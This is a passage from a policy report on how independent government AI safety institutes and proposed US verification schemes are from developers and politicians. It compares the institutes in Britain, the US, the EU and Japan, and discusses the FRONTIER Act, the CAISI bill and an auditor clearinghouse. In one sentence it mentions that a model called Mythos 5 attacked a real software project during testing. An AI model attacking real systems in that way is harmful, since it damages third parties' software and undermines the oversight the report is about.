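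A weak test could also spread abroad if NIST adopted it, because the international network drew on a NIST draft for its first guidance. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to resist standards from an American body that the industry pays for. Those governments might accept the same standards more readily if NIST adopted them.

### If the institute supervised the body

As a supervisor, the centre could approve SAFA's tests, see the raw results and repeat some of the evaluations itself. Suppose SAFA tested 40 models a year and the centre retested four at random. If SAFA had been too lenient with ten of the 40, the centre would have about a 70 per cent chance of retesting at least one of them. If SAFA had been too lenient with only two, the chance would be about 19 per cent. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing frequent leniency than occasional leniency, unless the centre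 also deliberately chooses the most important models.

To do this properly, the centre would need legal powers to demand models and to order SAFA to correct its tests. Congress could give these powers to the centre, or to the SEC, with the centre as its technical adviser. The SEC has experience of supervising a private regulator, but its present authority concerns securities, so the second option would probably also need a new law. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* recommends that any mandatory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

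If the centre supervised SAFA, it would have to criticise SAFA's tests as well as the companies' models, while relying on the same few companies for information about both. The White House would also gain influence over SAFA through the centre, and an administration in a dispute with one developer could press for a test on which that company's model did badly. If the centre lacked the staff to supervise SAFA, SAFA's approval would look official even though no one in government had checked it.

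Governments may decide not to leave standards to the companies. On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed that NIST write the safety standards and that developers give qualified testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Australia announced on 10 November that it would create a regulator to enforce mandatory protections and that its AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said when the rules would begin or which models they would cover. Under either plan SAFA could still propose tests, but a public body would decide whether they were good enough.

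## What the cases share, and which safeguards would help

Taxpayers fund the British, American, European and Japanese bodies, so developers' money is not the main threat to their independence. Developers' influence comes mostly from holding the models and employing many of the people who understand them. All four bodies also answer to politicians who have other business with the same companies, such as investment and trade disputes. The table shows where each body stood in early December 2026.

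| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Public; Anthropic helps fund a separate research programme | Public; about $10 million a year | Public; one study called the planned budget inadequate | Public; large one-off increase in 2025 |
| People | Some declarations published; no full list of the advisory board | Director removed after four days; an adviser sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board | Scientific panel members may not work for AI providers | Director also works for an insurance group |
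| Access to models | Voluntary; missed Mythos 5.1 before release | Voluntary; agreements with five developers | Legal right since August 2026 | Voluntary; plans to test models under memoranda |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes critical findings; no public rule on what it withholds | Guidance continues; findings about models have stopped | No model evaluation announced | Publishes guides, not findings about frontier models |
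| Political control | Division of the prime minister's office | Staff reportedly answer to the White House | Part of the Commission, with powers set by law | Cabinet Office and twelve other ministries and agencies oversee it |

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position. It can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses, but it has had that power for only four months. The British institute has the best record of publishing. It criticised models from OpenAI and Anthropic within a month, even though it has no power to compel developers. Its freedom to publish therefore doesn't come from a legal right of access, though such a right might protect that freedom if a developer objected to what it published.

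In the United States, the White House seems to have had more influence over the centre than any developer. White House officials reportedly objected to one director's past employer and took over part of the centre's management, and the centre stopped publishing findings about models. Rules against company influence would have prevented very little of this.

Japan's institute has faced few conflicts, partly because it has done little testing. It can write a guide to red teaming without anyone's permission, but it will need the companies' consent to test their new models. Meanwhile, its government is asking at least one of those companies to invest more.

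### Declarations, recusal and company seats

Published declarations of interest would have helped most in the case of Matt Clifford. His register was out of date, so it was unclear whether he was still on the British institute's advisory board when he joined Anthropic. A rule requiring advisers to report a new job before starting it, and the department to publish the change within a month, would have settled the question. Advisers would lose some privacy, which may put off a few candidates. Declarations would have revealed nothing about Elizabeth Kelly, who had not previously worked at a developer.

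Paul Christiano is already recused from matters involving OpenAI, but the public knows the terms mainly from the OpenAI Foundation. The American centre could publish them itself and name the official who decides whether a matter concerns OpenAI. A published recusal might also have helped Collin Burns, because the White House would have found it harder to cite his past at Anthropic if he had already withdrawn from matters involving the company. It would not have helped if the real objection was political.

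Recusal removes expertise from an evaluation, and this affects small institutes most. If two members of a team of twelve must recuse themselves, the evaluation loses a sixth of the staff, and those two may be the only people who have worked on a similar model.

Limits on company seats would suit the group in the NIST consortium that drafts standards. NIST could limit developers to, say, three of the group's twelve places and rotate them every two years. Keeping companies in a minority matters more than rotation, which would do little alone because each new developer would have much the same interest in an easy test as the last. Rotation would also remove experienced engineers just as they had learned how the group works.

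Such limits would not have changed the drafting of the EU code, because independent experts wrote it. The complaint was about private meetings with companies.

### Minutes and deadlines for publication

Public minutes would have shown whether that complaint was justified. If the Commission had published who met the drafters in the final weeks and what changes they asked for, readers could have compared those requests with the final text. Similar minutes would show what developers do in the NIST consortium. American law requires formal advisory committees to keep minutes, but the consortium probably isn't one.

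People speak less freely when they expect to be quoted, and an engineer should not have to describe a model's weakness in public. An institute could publish minutes that list who attended, the subject and any proposed changes of wording, and keep technical details in a closed annex. Writing and checking the minutes would still slow the work.

A duty to publish within a fixed time would have made the biggest difference in the United States. The law could have given the centre 90 days from the end of an evaluation to publish its main findings, and allowed a delay only for a written reason and until a stated date. Officials could still have held back dangerous details, but they could not have stopped publishing reports without explanation. In Britain, the same rule would let readers see whether the institute had dropped an unfavourable report.

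A duty to publish could lead an institute to reveal a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed it. Testers working to a deadline may also make mistakes. If access is voluntary, a company that knows the institute must publish may decide not to supply its next model. The duty would be safer if the institute also had a legal right of access.

### Access and funding

A legal right of access would have strengthened Britain's position when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but probably not enough to outweigh the White House's request and its power to block exports. The right would help more when a company refuses simply because it prefers not to be tested. It would also give Australia something firmer than a memorandum that promises "technical exchanges".

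Legal compulsion can make developers less cooperative. Even if a law makes a company hand over a model, it can't easily make an engineer volunteer that the model performs much better when it keeps notes. Developers now give Britain's institute tools and details of safeguards that they do not make public, but a company under a legal order might supply only what the order lists. Keeping copies of an unreleased model in more places also creates more chances for someone to steal it.

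Multi-year funding would help Japan's institute in particular. Its extra ¥8.8 billion came from a single supplementary budget, and an institute can't safely offer specialists permanent jobs on one year's money. The American centre could plan better too, although a guaranteed budget would not have protected its directors or its reports. Legislators would lose some control, and could be committed to several years of funding for an institute that does poor work.

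### How air accident investigators use the industry

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has long had a similar problem. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, and the people who know most about a crashed aircraft usually work for the company that built it. The board finds the probable cause and recommends changes, but leaves the regulation of airlines and manufacturers to the Federal Aviation Administration.

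Under the board's party system, investigators invite organisations that can supply technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. Their specialists join working groups, each led by a member of the board's staff. An engine maker's engineer might help take apart a damaged engine and check the group's notes for errors. At the end, each party may submit its own view of the cause, which the board places in a public file.

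The companies may not lead the investigation or send lawyers or insurers as their representatives. They take no part in the board's own analysis or in its vote on the cause, and they may not release information about the investigation without permission. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published details, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that blew off a 737 in flight, because the company had discussed the investigation with journalists.

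In the 1990s the board commissioned a study from the research organisation RAND, which warned that companies expecting lawsuits have an interest in the outcome of an investigation and recommended using more outside experts. The parties do check each other to some extent, because an airline gains if the fault lies in the aircraft and the manufacturer gains if it lies in the maintenance. A test of a single unreleased model has no such check, and inviting a rival developer to provide one would expose trade secrets.

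The comparison with the NTSB works better for incidents than for routine testing. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July, the British institute investigated a failure that its own test design had contributed to. Under an arrangement like the NTSB's, a separate body would have led the inquiry, and the institute and Anthropic would have supplied facts but not written the conclusion. The software's maintainer could also have been a party to the inquiry. The NTSB's timeline would be harder to adopt, because its major investigations often take a year or more, and by then developers may have replaced the model.

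The board's legal position is also less secure than its rules suggest. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party, but President Trump dismissed its vice-chair in May 2025.

### A legal basis for the American centre

Congress has never formally authorised the American centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants to change this so that each new administration does not start again with a new agency. His bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials CAISI from the name it received in June 2025.

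The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. The bill would have the centre measure the risks of frontier models and would permit cooperation with institutes abroad, according to the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), a Democratic co-sponsor. The committee also added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research.

Money was the main disagreement. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present allocation. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, the figure in his own June draft, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The bill would not guarantee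 multi-year funding, because Congress would still have to provide the authorised money through later spending bills.

A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop the White House from choosing its managers or delaying its reports. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported establishing the centre in law but said it should concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. If Congress took that advice, the centre could become more secure but do less testing.

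### Outside verification under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more ambitious bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a market of licensed private evaluators, called independent verification organisations. It would base each developer's duties on its size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Outside check |
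|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | The audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

If a company's plan promises one test for cyberattack skills a year, an auditor confirms that the test took place, while a verifier judges whether one test a year is enough. The verifier must decide whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Discrimination and most invasions of privacy fall outside this definition.

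Several provisions would protect the verifiers' judgement. An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report where its money comes from. A verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its report would have to describe any important limit on that access. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the text. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were actually independent.

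The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. This resembles the duty to publish discussed above, but it falls on the company, so the White House could not stop publication just by telling the centre not to publish. However, the company may remove details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover much of any safety report. It must explain each removal, and officials can ask for a review. The bill exempts the full report from the freedom of information law, so the public could not obtain it from the government.

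The bill has a larger gap, because each developer would choose its own licensed verifier. A verifier that wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient. The government could revoke its licence if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe, but that penalty might come years later. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection would encourage new firms to enter the market but give them less reason to be careful.

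The American centre would have a smaller role than its supporters first planned. Under the June draft, it would have certified the verifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The July bill instead gives licensing to a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary. The verifiers, not the centre, would get the right of access. A politician would make the most important decision, because the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

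King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this model of verification, also supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry had already objected to the audits and data-sharing in the June draft.

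### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. They say that safety claims now rest entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies select. This overlooks the public institutes' work but fairly describes most of the private market.

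Suppose there are six accredited auditors and one is lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can hire the lenient one every year. If a clearinghouse assigns auditors at random each year, the developer has a 1 in 6 chance of getting the lenient one in any year and a 1 in 216 chance of getting it three years running. The other auditors' reports would also make the lenient one easier to spot. But each new auditor would need time to learn the developer's systems, and more firms would see the developer's secrets.

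Garcia and Siegel Singh rely on private auditors partly because they think independent federal agencies are losing their independence. They cite two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright*, which reduced the weight courts give to agencies' reading of the law, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's dismissal of a federal trade commissioner. But the clearinghouse could have the same problem, because an administration that controlled it could assign the strictest auditor to a company it disliked unless the law required random assignment.

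Another weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. The FRONTIER Act would require outside verification for the largest companies but let them pick the verifier. Combining the two plans would remove the main fault in each.

### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and the clearinghouse was still a proposal in a memo. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that no bill from Obernolte's package had reached the House floor, and there is no sign of a vote since. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

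*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

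It would also change how the bill treats state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, so no state could make up for a weak federal scheme. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that some senior Democrats had already rejected the June draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

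Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a Democrat, to chair the committee that handles the FRONTIER Act. A stricter bill could therefore pass the House. In the Senate it would normally need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Trump could still veto it. The bill for the centre has a better chance because Republicans and Democrats on the science committee backed it unanimously and the White House has supported the idea.
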